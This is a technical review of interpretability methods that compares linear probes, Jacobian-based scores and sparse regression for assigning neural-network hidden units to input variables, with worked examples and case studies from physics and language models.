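# Assigning hidden units to input variables: how probes, Jacobians and sparse regression compare

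## What does it mean to assign a hidden unit to an input variable?

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing layers of intermediate numbers, the values of its hidden units. Training determines how the network computes these numbers but doesn't label what they represent. To assign hidden units to input variables, a researcher looks for the unit whose value represents a particular variable, such as temperature or the brightness of an event in a detector.

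*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces the practice of assigning hidden units to input variables back to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected text-processing networks neuron by neuron found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets. By 2019 others had automated the search by training a classifier to predict a concept from a whole layer and using the classifier's weights to pick out neurons. Safety researchers hope that such knowledge will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour, while scientists who train networks on physical data want to know which physics the network has learned.

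### Units, variables and the score matrix

A network computes a list of numbers z from an input x, then uses z to compute either an output y, such as a forecast, or a reconstruction x̂ of the input. A network that reconstructs its input is called an autoencoder. Its encoder computes z from x, and its decoder computes x̂ from z.

A unit is one coordinate of z. It may be a neuron, a latent dimension of an autoencoder, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second model trained to express a network's activations as a sum of a few latents from a large set. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

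An input variable, or observed variable, is a measured quantity in the input or a labelled property of the input. A generative factor is a hidden quantity that an experimenter used to produce synthetic inputs, so it serves as the right answer in tests. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with an electric circuit. The factors are ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage, while the input consists of recordings from an ammeter, a voltmeter, a thermometer and a thermal camera. Resistance in this circuit depends linearly on temperature, so a unit that tracks one also tracks the other, and no amount of data from the circuit can show which of the two the unit should be assigned to.

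A score matrix has one row per unit and one column per variable, and each entry measures how strongly to assign that unit to that variable. In the invented example below, for a small weather network, each entry is the share of the variable's variance that a linear fit on that unit alone explains.

| | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Unit 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Unit 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

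*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines a stricter version for generative factors, with no negative entries and every column summing to one. The layout is a convention, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) puts the factors in the rows and the units in the columns.

### Three meanings of "the temperature unit"

"Unit 7 is the temperature unit" is a localisation claim, meaning a claim that a particular small set of units holds or handles a variable. People mean at least three things by such claims.

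Assigning a hidden unit to an input variable, such as temperature, may mean that someone can estimate the variable from the unit's value alone. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) give an example with apples in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, a neural response that tracks colour also predicts ripeness, even though a change in ripeness alone would not change the response.

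Someone who assigns a hidden unit to temperature may mean that the unit is responsive, so that it changes when temperature changes and everything else stays fixed. If temperature and humidity vary independently with equal variance, a unit equal to temperature plus ten times humidity is responsive to temperature, but 99% of its variance comes from humidity, so you can learn almost nothing about the temperature from its value.

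Or they may mean that the unit is used, in the sense that the network relies on it when it uses temperature. Testing this takes an intervention: the researcher changes the unit's value by hand while the network runs and watches what happens downstream. An ablation is an intervention that sets the unit to zero or to its average. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer activations whose replacement flipped the predicted count although little of the count was readable from them. In the final layer the pattern reversed, with the count easy to read and replacement without effect. (The experiment replaced the whole activation vector at an image position, so its evidence concerns groups of units.)

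Some definitions require several of these properties together. For Barez and colleagues, a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activation is large wherever the word "blue" appears and near zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. It treats none of these as the correct notion of representation, but maintains that decoding a variable with a linear model cannot establish use. The word "sensitivity" is also ambiguous, because Pohl and colleagues use it for a measure of information, and so of readability, whereas engineers usually mean a derivative.

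### Three scores and their directions

A probe score measures how well a separate model, trained while the network stays frozen, predicts the variable from the unit. A Jacobian score is the size of a partial derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives between two sets of quantities. A sparse regression score is the size of the unit's coefficient in a regression that predicts the variable from all units together, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The standard method is the Lasso.

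Each of these can run in more than one direction. In neuroscience, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) distinguishes decoding models, which predict properties of the stimulus from brain responses, from encoding models, which predict the responses from the stimulus. The same choice exists for artificial networks. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) breaks a transformer's activations down into contributions from hidden variables, and points out that a linear probe is the regression in the opposite direction, from activations to variables.

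With one unit and one variable, it hardly matters whether we predict the variable from the unit or the unit from the variable, because a straight-line fit explains the same share of variance either way. With many units, it matters a great deal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels (the small cells of a brain scan) that share noise, but only one carries information about the stimulus. A linear decoder gives the uninformative voxel a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise in the other. An encoding model fitted to enough data would give the uninformative voxel a weight near zero. In a network, a unit that gets its weight by cancelling noise in other units is a suppressor unit.

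The derivative of a hidden unit with respect to an input measures the unit's responsiveness. Two other derivatives measure how the network uses the unit. In an autoencoder, this is the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the unit, and in a predicting network it is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit. A study can get responsiveness right and miss use, or the reverse. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) criticizes score matrices computed from the encoder alone because they show which latents correlate with the true factors but not which latents drive what the decoder generates.

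### Why raw scores are not comparable

If we multiply unit 1 by ten and divide by ten every weight through which later layers receive it, the network still computes the same function. A linear probe without a penalty predicts temperature from the unit as well as before. But the unit's derivative with respect to the input grows tenfold, while the output's derivative with respect to the unit shrinks tenfold, as does the coefficient that a regression needs to predict temperature from the unit. The change can also alter which units the Lasso selects, because the Lasso penalizes coefficients by their size and the enlarged unit needs a smaller one.

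Nothing in the network fixes the scale at which a hidden unit represents a variable. In the circuit example, Joshi and colleagues count units equal to 2 × temperature, −1 × resistance, 0.5 × current and 3 × voltage as a perfect recovery of the four factors. Researchers usually standardise every unit and variable to mean zero and variance one, which Eastwood and colleagues assume from the start, but this leaves the sign arbitrary. *Integrating Neural Encoders in Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Multimodal Data* (2026), which places learned units inside a statistical regression, shows that flipping a unit's sign together with the signs of its coefficients does not change the fit, and recommends interpreting magnitudes and rankings.

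Standardising makes the entries within one matrix comparable, but a derivative of 0.5 is still not comparable with an explained variance of 0.5, so comparisons between kinds of score usually look at how each ranks the units. Forcing each column to sum to one hides how large its scores were. If every humidity score in the table above were ten times smaller, the normalised column would be the same, and a variable that no unit predicts well would seem as clearly assigned as any other.

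### From scores to an assignment

Turning a matrix of scores into an assignment requires a rule, and different rules can give different assignments. In the weather table, if each variable goes to the unit with the largest entry in its column, unit 1 gets both temperature and humidity. If each unit instead goes to the variable with the largest entry in its row, units 1 and 2 become temperature units and unit 3, which predicts almost nothing, becomes the humidity unit. A threshold of 0.3 assigns temperature to units 1 and 2 and humidity to unit 1, and leaves unit 3 unassigned. A one-to-one matching that maximises the total score assigns humidity to unit 1 and temperature to unit 2 (0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85), even though unit 1 is the best single predictor of temperature.

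*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the largest entry, assigning each direction that its derivative-based method finds in a network to the hidden state that the direction overlaps most. The mean correlation coefficient, a common score for learned representations, uses one-to-one matching. Such matching works well when every variable has its own unit, but badly when several units carry much the same information, because only one of them can be matched to the variable. Every rule that works entry by entry fails on a distributed code, in which a variable can be recovered only from several units together. Joshi and colleagues construct an example in which voltage equals the square root of a₁² + a₂², where a₁ and a₂ are two units, and neither unit alone predicts it.

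Some researchers avoid the choice by building the assignment into the model. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), motivated by climate data, lets each observed variable depend on only one latent, so every column of the decoder's score matrix has a single non-zero entry. Others search a trained network for the assignment. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied SAEs to GraphCast, a global weather model, and found latents with a physical interpretation. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) then compared such latents with measured properties of cyclones, choosing from 4,096 latents, of which 32 are active at any point of the model's grid. It uses "readout" only for a latent that has been compared with an external physical quantity, and the term implies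 only that the quantity can be read from the latent.

### A case from neutrino physics

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026), the three meanings gave different answers for the same network, PolarBERT. This model processes simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino telescope made of light sensors in the Antarctic ice. It condenses the light pulses of each event into a summary of 256 numbers, from which a small additional network, the direction head, estimates the neutrino's direction. The team standardised the summary and trained an SAE to rewrite it as 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active in an average event. The probes, Jacobians and SAE all used this standardised summary, which avoids the scaling problem.

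The variables were properties of whole events, including the total charge (a measure of brightness) and the share of "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector did not fully digitise and which are more prone to noise. Latent 640 marked bright, clean events. Given one such event and one dim event with a high share of auxiliary pulses, the latent is higher for the bright one 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To guard against confounding, the team repeated the comparison on events matched for pulse count, charge and direction, and the figure stayed at 79% or above. As expected for a latent that marks bright, clean events, it also fell when the researchers added artificial auxiliary pulses to the input and when they deleted pulses at random.

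The direction head makes almost no use of latent 640. Zeroing it raised the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that are active equally often. For scale, replacing the entire summary with its average moved the estimate by 56.4°.

Latent 973 shows almost the opposite pattern. Its average activation rises with total charge, and it changes when the input charges are rescaled, but it separates individual high-charge events from low-charge ones barely better than chance (53%). Yet zeroing it raised the direction error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Raising the latent also does damage, so the head seems to depend on it staying near its natural value, whatever it represents. The effect of zeroing therefore doesn't show that the head uses 973 to measure brightness.

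The Jacobian gave a third result. The team computed the derivatives of the estimated direction with respect to the 256 numbers and combined them over 8,000 events. A single axis accounted for 98% of the combined sensitivity on separate data. It did not align with any of the latents that had passed the team's tests, or with the directions that linear probes had found for charge or auxiliary share. The axis describes the events as a group more than individually. It captured none of the median event's sensitivity, and the total came from a minority of highly responsive events.

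Sparse regression showed how much information was spread across multiple latents. The team used least-angle regression, a close relative of the Lasso that adds latents one at a time, to predict five properties of the shape and timing of the light. Reaching 90% of the accuracy available from all 1,024 latents took 32 latents for an event's duration and 128 or 256 for each of the other four properties. Because the method picks latents greedily, smaller sets might reach the same accuracy.

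Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the direction error. Zeroing latent 640, which the direction head had not used, raised the predicted error by roughly a third. The corresponding latents in three independently trained SAEs also passed the test for use. A claim that "the network" uses a unit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part of the network uses it.

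## What does it show that a variable can be predicted from a unit?

If a probe predicts a variable well from a unit, the unit's value is enough to estimate the variable, at least on inputs like those in the experiment. This was true of latent 640 of PolarBERT, although the direction head barely used that latent. But a unit can also score well because it tracks something correlated with the variable, and a probe on many units can score well by memorising its training examples. Sometimes the variable is already easy to predict from the input, so a probe on an untrained network would do just as well. Researchers have developed a baseline for each of these cases.

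### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher freezes the network so that fitting the probe cannot change it, then runs it on many inputs and records the activations and the variable's value for each. They fit the probe on one part of these pairs and score it on the rest. Near-duplicate inputs should stay on the same side of the split. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed models that predict how a simulated environment will change, and kept each recorded episode whole when splitting the data.

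For a numerical variable the usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the mean, and it can be negative on new data. For a categorical variable, researchers often report accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy depends on how common each category is. If 90% of events are dim, a probe that always answers "dim" is 90% accurate. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on how common the categories are. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The 91% reported above for latent 640 is an AUC.

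A linear probe can score low even when a unit's value fully determines the variable. Suppose the variable equals the square of the unit's value, and the unit's values are symmetric around zero. A linear probe then gets an R² of zero, although a quadratic fit would recover the variable exactly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced a similar case in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. When they transformed the true state with an invertible nonlinear map, linear probes did poorly while nonlinear probes stayed at an R² of 1. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on benchmark questions, therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence.

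In another version of the cart simulation, the representation was an exact copy of the state, but the researchers added noise to the model's rule for predicting the next state. The controller's performance fell, but linear and nonlinear probes both stayed at R² = 1 because they measured only how well the representation recorded the present state.

### One unit, k units or the whole layer

A single-unit probe fits one slope and one intercept, and its score is one entry in the score matrix. A k-unit probe predicts the variable from the best k units, and a whole-layer probe uses all of them. If the whole layer predicts temperature with an R² of 0.9 and the best single unit reaches 0.88, it is reasonable to look for a temperature unit. If the best single unit reaches only 0.1, the information is spread across units.

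Finding the best k units is hard because a layer of 4,096 units contains more than 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared several shortcuts in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probing for over 100 features in seven language models. One ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the feature. Another trains a probe on the whole layer with the Lasso's penalty and ranks neurons by the size of their weights. For small k, the team also used an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the best set among the neurons that pass a first filter. The filter scores neurons one at a time, so it can discard neurons that are informative only in combination.

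The unit has to be selected using only the training data. Among 10,000 units of pure noise, the best one will typically explain about 15% of a variable's variance on the 100 examples used to select it, and none on fresh examples.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how few neurons a probe needs. They ranked the 9,984 neurons of the language model BERT by probe weights and retrained a probe on the top of the list. With 400 neurons, it labelled words by part of speech with 95.9% accuracy, against 96.0% with all neurons. A more complex grammatical labelling task required 1,500 neurons. The neurons left out may also carry the information. On the complex task, the probe got 71% of the labels right when the team kept a random fifth of the neurons and zeroed the rest, compared with 75% for the top fifth.

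SAEs are meant to give each concept its own latent, which could make latents better suited to small probes than neurons are. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, trained probes on 16 or 128 of them, and compared these with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and reported its score on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. It also did not help on average when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

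Other researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues got closer to that result when they took each latent's maximum over all the words of a text, which raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last word. When the team gave those probes the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

### Units that score well through correlation

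Let x₁ and x₂ be two variables with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.9, and let a unit z copy x₁ exactly. The unit never receives x₂. The best linear prediction of x₂ from the unit is 0.9z, and the variance of its error is

1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19,

so the unit scores R² = 0.81 for x₂. Now add a second unit, equal to x₂ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. It does receive x₂, but its R² is only 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A rule that gives each variable to the highest-scoring unit would assign x₂ to the copy of x₁. More data would not help, because 0.81 is the correct value of the score.

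It helps to use data in which the two variables vary independently. The copy's score for x₂ then drops to zero, as it does if the researcher compares only examples with the same x₁. Gurnee and colleagues describe how hard it is to build such data for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only names of people, a neuron that responds to all political content will look like a politician neuron. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will also look like one, because few random words refer to people.

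The team also used the pattern of errors as a clue to what a neuron responds to. If a neuron fires on nearly all the French text but also on much other text, it may respond to something broader than French or to several unrelated things. If it fires only on French text but fails to fire on much of it, it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

Kantamneni and colleagues found single latents that scored well for accidental reasons. One separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase, so assigning it to the English words would be more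 accurate than assigning it to the concept.

Errors in the labels can also lower a good unit's score. One latent reached an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but many of the sentences on which it differed from the labels really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the original labels for a quarter of them.

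### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many inputs and parameters can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appears. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

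| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equal on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

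Probes on fewer units can memorise less. In the BERT experiment, Durrani and colleagues found that selectivity rose from 14.5 with all neurons to 31.7 with the selected 400. A single-unit probe has only one slope and one intercept, so it can memorise almost nothing, and control tasks therefore matter mainly for probes on large groups of units.

Later work disputed the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always gets the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should learn them from any representation. But a representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes random tags easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic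 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then gets a worse score, even if it is eventually accurate.

A control with random labels does not reveal that the unit is copying x₁. If the researcher shuffles the values of x₂ across all examples, the unit predicts the shuffled values with an R² of about zero, and its selectivity is the full 0.81. The shuffle has to preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's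 position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was still higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so their predictions depended on more than position.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Even a selective probe may succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned. To check, researchers fit the same probe to a network of the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, turns this comparison into a significance test. With B randomised networks, the p-value is

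p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

One test compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but their results did not differ detectably from those on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the results differed detectably only at the middle layers.

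A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The word embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer, gave an R² of about 0.45. After layers with random weights, R² was about 0.38. By the end of the network, the trained layers gave better predictions than the random ones, so training them had helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

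A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, compared probes on a trained network that designs molecules with probes on an untrained copy. The two sets of probes predicted every chemical property tested about equally well, with a difference of 0.005 for drug-likeness. The researchers concluded that the properties were readable because of how the architecture represents atoms and bonds.

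Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on a language model but froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random initial values. On a benchmark that tests how precisely individual latents match concepts, these restricted SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Each SAE had at least 73,728 latents, so some may match a given label reasonably well by chance.

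A chemist can predict drug-likeness even from the untrained network, so being able to predict a variable from a trained network does not show that training taught the network that variable. The random baseline does not make the predictions themselves wrong.

### Why random features are enough

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random networks do so well. Imagine a layer in which each unit computes a random function of the input, for example a cosine wave with a random direction and offset. Call the function ψ(x; ω), where ω stands for the random choices. Many smooth variables can be written as a weighted average over all such functions:

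v(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x; ω).

A real layer contains only d of these functions, with random choices ω₁ to ω_d. If we give unit i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d and add up the results, we get a linear readout of the layer. This sum is a sample average, so it approaches the true average as the layer gets wider. If no unit's output exceeds K in size and the mean square of β is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. For k variables, the bound is kK²R²/d. (R here measures how large the weights must be and is unrelated to the R² score.) Variables that change abruptly need larger weights, and therefore wider layers to keep the same bound.

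The team proved this for sufficiently wide layers, then used a simulation to check how wide they need to be. In the simulation, two generative factors pass through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then through a small neural network. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered both factors with an R² close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, the probe's results did not distinguish the random network from one trained to report the factors.

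The argument depends on combining many units. It gives no reason to expect a single random unit to predict the variable, so it is a weaker objection to a high single-unit score than to a high whole-layer score.

### Reverse R²

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish a layer from which factors are readable from what they call a linear world model, in which the factors account for most of the layer's variance. To tell the two apart they run the regression backwards and predict the activations from the factors. If f(x) is the vector of activations, v(x) the vector of factors, and W and μ the best linear coefficients and constants,

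reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − W v(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where E denotes the average over inputs. Suppose two of a layer's 100 units carry two independent factors exactly, the other 98 are unrelated to them, and all have variance one. The ordinary, forward R² is 1 because the probe can ignore the 98. Reverse R² is 2/100 = 0.02.

With a single variable and standardised units, reverse R² is the average of the single-unit R² values in that variable's column of the score matrix. If the variable is the sum of a layer's 100 independent units, all with equal variance, its forward R² from the whole layer is 1. Each single-unit R² is only 0.01, so the reverse R² is also 0.01.

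In the simulation, the random networks levelled off at a reverse R² of about 0.2. For the trained networks, reverse R² depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. At a width of 1,024 it reached 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without, although forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. The team attributes this to the large weights needed to read a factor from a direction in which the activations barely vary. Penalising those weights pushes the network to give the factors more of the variance in its activations.

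### Pretrained vision models

The team then tested existing general-purpose image models. They generated cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, in two visual styles, and probed for the 12 coordinates that specify the figures' positions. DINOv3-B/16 gave a forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Part of that gap came from the probe's penalty on large coefficients, which affects the random network more because its activations vary less. When the team tuned the penalty for each network, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.66.

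The reverse scores were much lower, at 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. The team compared each score with the maximum possible for that layer. A linear fit on 12 factors can account for at most 12 directions of variation, so reverse R² cannot exceed the share of the layer's variance in its 12 largest principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. In one of the two styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of its maximum and the random one 5%.

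It took 17 principal components to account for 90% of the variance that the positions could explain in the pretrained model, compared with 55 to 59 in random versions. Each component is a combination of units, so this does not show that the positions are encoded in 17 units.

A probe fitted on one visual style also transferred better to the other in the pretrained model. Its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for the random network. All six vision transformers tested had a higher reverse R² than their random counterparts. But within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) and a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257). Positions were easier to predict from the larger model's activity but explained less of it. On photographs of celebrities with 40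 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and random ones 7% to 11%.

Some standard test images gave the opposite result. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects in simple scenes, the pretrained and random versions of DINOv3-B/16 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the random version had a much higher reverse R² (0.67 against 0.11). A few factors explain most of the pixel variation in such pictures (the pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84), so a random network that stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. But the pretrained version scored slightly higher when the team encoded circular factors as plain numbers instead of points on a circle.

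Kutluozen and colleagues treat reverse R² as a one-sided test. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but a high score does not establish one. Reverse R² will be low even when a network encodes a factor faithfully, if it does so along a curved path through its activations or in a direction with little variance.

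## What does a Jacobian score measure?

A Jacobian score is the size of a derivative, so software can compute it from the network's weights and the input, without labels or a second model. But a derivative describes the network at only one input, so the researcher has to decide how to combine many derivatives into one score that describes a whole dataset, as a probe's R² does.

### Three Jacobians

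In symbols, the three kinds of derivative introduced earlier are:

| Jacobian | Entry | What the entry measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unit by input | ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ | How fast unit i changes with input variable j |
| Reconstruction by unit | ∂x̂ⱼ/∂zᵢ | How fast the reconstruction of variable j changes with unit i |
| Output by unit | ∂yₖ/∂zᵢ | How fast output k changes with unit i |

These Jacobians can give different assignments even in a small linear network. In the earlier example of two standardised variables with a correlation of 0.9, if an autoencoder's only unit, z, copies x₁, the unit-by-input derivatives are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The best reconstruction of x₂ from this unit is 0.9z, so the reconstruction-by-unit derivatives are 1 and 0.9, which link the unit to both variables even though it is computed from x₁ alone. A large decoder derivative can therefore come from a correlation in the training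 data, just as a high probe score can.

If the output depends on the input only through the units, the chain rule connects the unit-by-input and output-by-unit tables:

∂yₖ/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ).

A unit contributes to the output's response to temperature only if the unit responds to temperature and the output responds to the unit. Contributions from different units can cancel, so the output may not respond to temperature even when several units do.

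Derivatives are harder to define for labelled properties. PolarBERT, for instance, receives individual light pulses, and one can raise an event's total charge by scaling up every pulse or by adding new ones. A unit may respond differently to the two changes, so its derivative with respect to total charge is undefined until someone specifies how the input changes.

### One score from many inputs

Let J(x) be one entry of a Jacobian at input x. Over N inputs, the usual summaries are

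- signed mean: (1/N) Σ J(xₙ)
- mean absolute value: (1/N) Σ |J(xₙ)|
- root mean square: √[(1/N) Σ J(xₙ)²]

Positive and negative responses cancel in the signed mean. The mean absolute value avoids this but loses the direction of the response. The root mean square also ignores signs, and it gives extra weight to inputs with large derivatives, so a small fraction of inputs can dominate it.

An invented unit shows how much a Jacobian score can depend on where the derivative is evaluated. Let x be a standard normal variable and let the unit be z = tanh(5x), a smooth step from −1 to 1. Its derivative is 5 at x = 0 but only about 0.0009 at x = 1, where the unit is saturated, meaning it has almost reached its maximum. The unit always has the same sign as x, and a linear probe predicts x from it with an R² of 0.73, so the small derivative at x = 1 does not mean that the unit is unrelated to x. Averaged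 over all inputs, the derivative is about 0.785, and about 77% of this average comes from the 16% of inputs within 0.2 of zero.

Now let the unit be z = x². Its derivative, 2x, is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half, so the signed mean is 0. The mean absolute derivative is about 1.6. The unit responds to x almost everywhere, but each of its values is equally likely to have come from x or −x, so no probe, however complex, can recover more than the size of x. The best prediction of x itself is always zero.

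The next table repeats the comparison after dividing each unit by its standard deviation, so that scale plays no part.

| Unit | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Best linear R² for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(5x) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| x² | 0 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 0 |

As a unit for x, x² scores higher than tanh(5x) by mean absolute derivative but lower by root mean square derivative. Only the signed mean derivative gives x² the same score as the linear probe. The two match because, for a normally distributed input, the signed mean derivative equals the slope of the best straight-line fit.

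Cancellation affects whole directions in a network as well as single entries. The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's tool for reading the intermediate states of language models, averages the derivatives of the final layer's state with respect to an earlier layer's state over many texts and word positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* expresses the length of the averaged response to a direction as the product of the response's average size, its consistency across later positions in a text, and its consistency across contexts, with both consistency factors between 0 and 1. Averaging therefore keeps directions that push the output the same way nearly everywhere, such as one for a document's overall topic, and suppresses directions with strong but varying effects, for instance because an earlier instruction has reversed their meaning. The average need not resemble the Jacobian at any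 single input, and a direction that survives averaging may account for very little of the variation in the model's activations.

### Multiplying by the input, and integrating along a path

A derivative measures how the output would respond to a change in a variable, but researchers often want to know how much the variable's present value contributed to the output. In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is w₁, but the contribution of x₁ is w₁x₁. Input × gradient extends this to nonlinear networks by multiplying each derivative by its input's value. For hidden units, the corresponding score is zᵢ · ∂yₖ/∂zᵢ, a first estimate of how much the output would fall if the unit were zero.

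Both versions assume a baseline of zero. In raw data zero may be meaningless, and in standardised data it is the average, so a variable at its average scores zero even if the output is very sensitive to it. For an SAE latent, zero means the latent is inactive, which is easier to interpret.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't solve the problem of saturation. At x = 1, input × gradient gives the tanh unit a score of 0.0009, although moving x from 0 to 1 raised the unit by 0.9999. For x², it overestimates the change, giving 2 instead of 1.

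Integrated gradients corrects both errors by adding up the derivatives along a straight path from a chosen baseline x′ to the input:

Aᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With one variable, the score is f(x) − f(x′), which is 0.9999 for the tanh unit and 1 for the square. With several variables, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). But the scores now depend on the baseline x′. If we start at x′ = −1 instead of 0, the score for x² at x = 1 is zero, because x² falls from 1 to 0 along the first half of the path and rises back to 1 along the second.

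*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a climate example of this dependence, using a network that other researchers had trained to estimate the Earth's average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0 °C, the largest contributions came from the tropics and subtropics. When the baseline was the average map for 1850–1880, land and mid-latitude oceans stood out, because the scores then explained warming since that period. A path between two realistic maps can also pass through maps that could never occur, where the network's derivatives may be unreliable.

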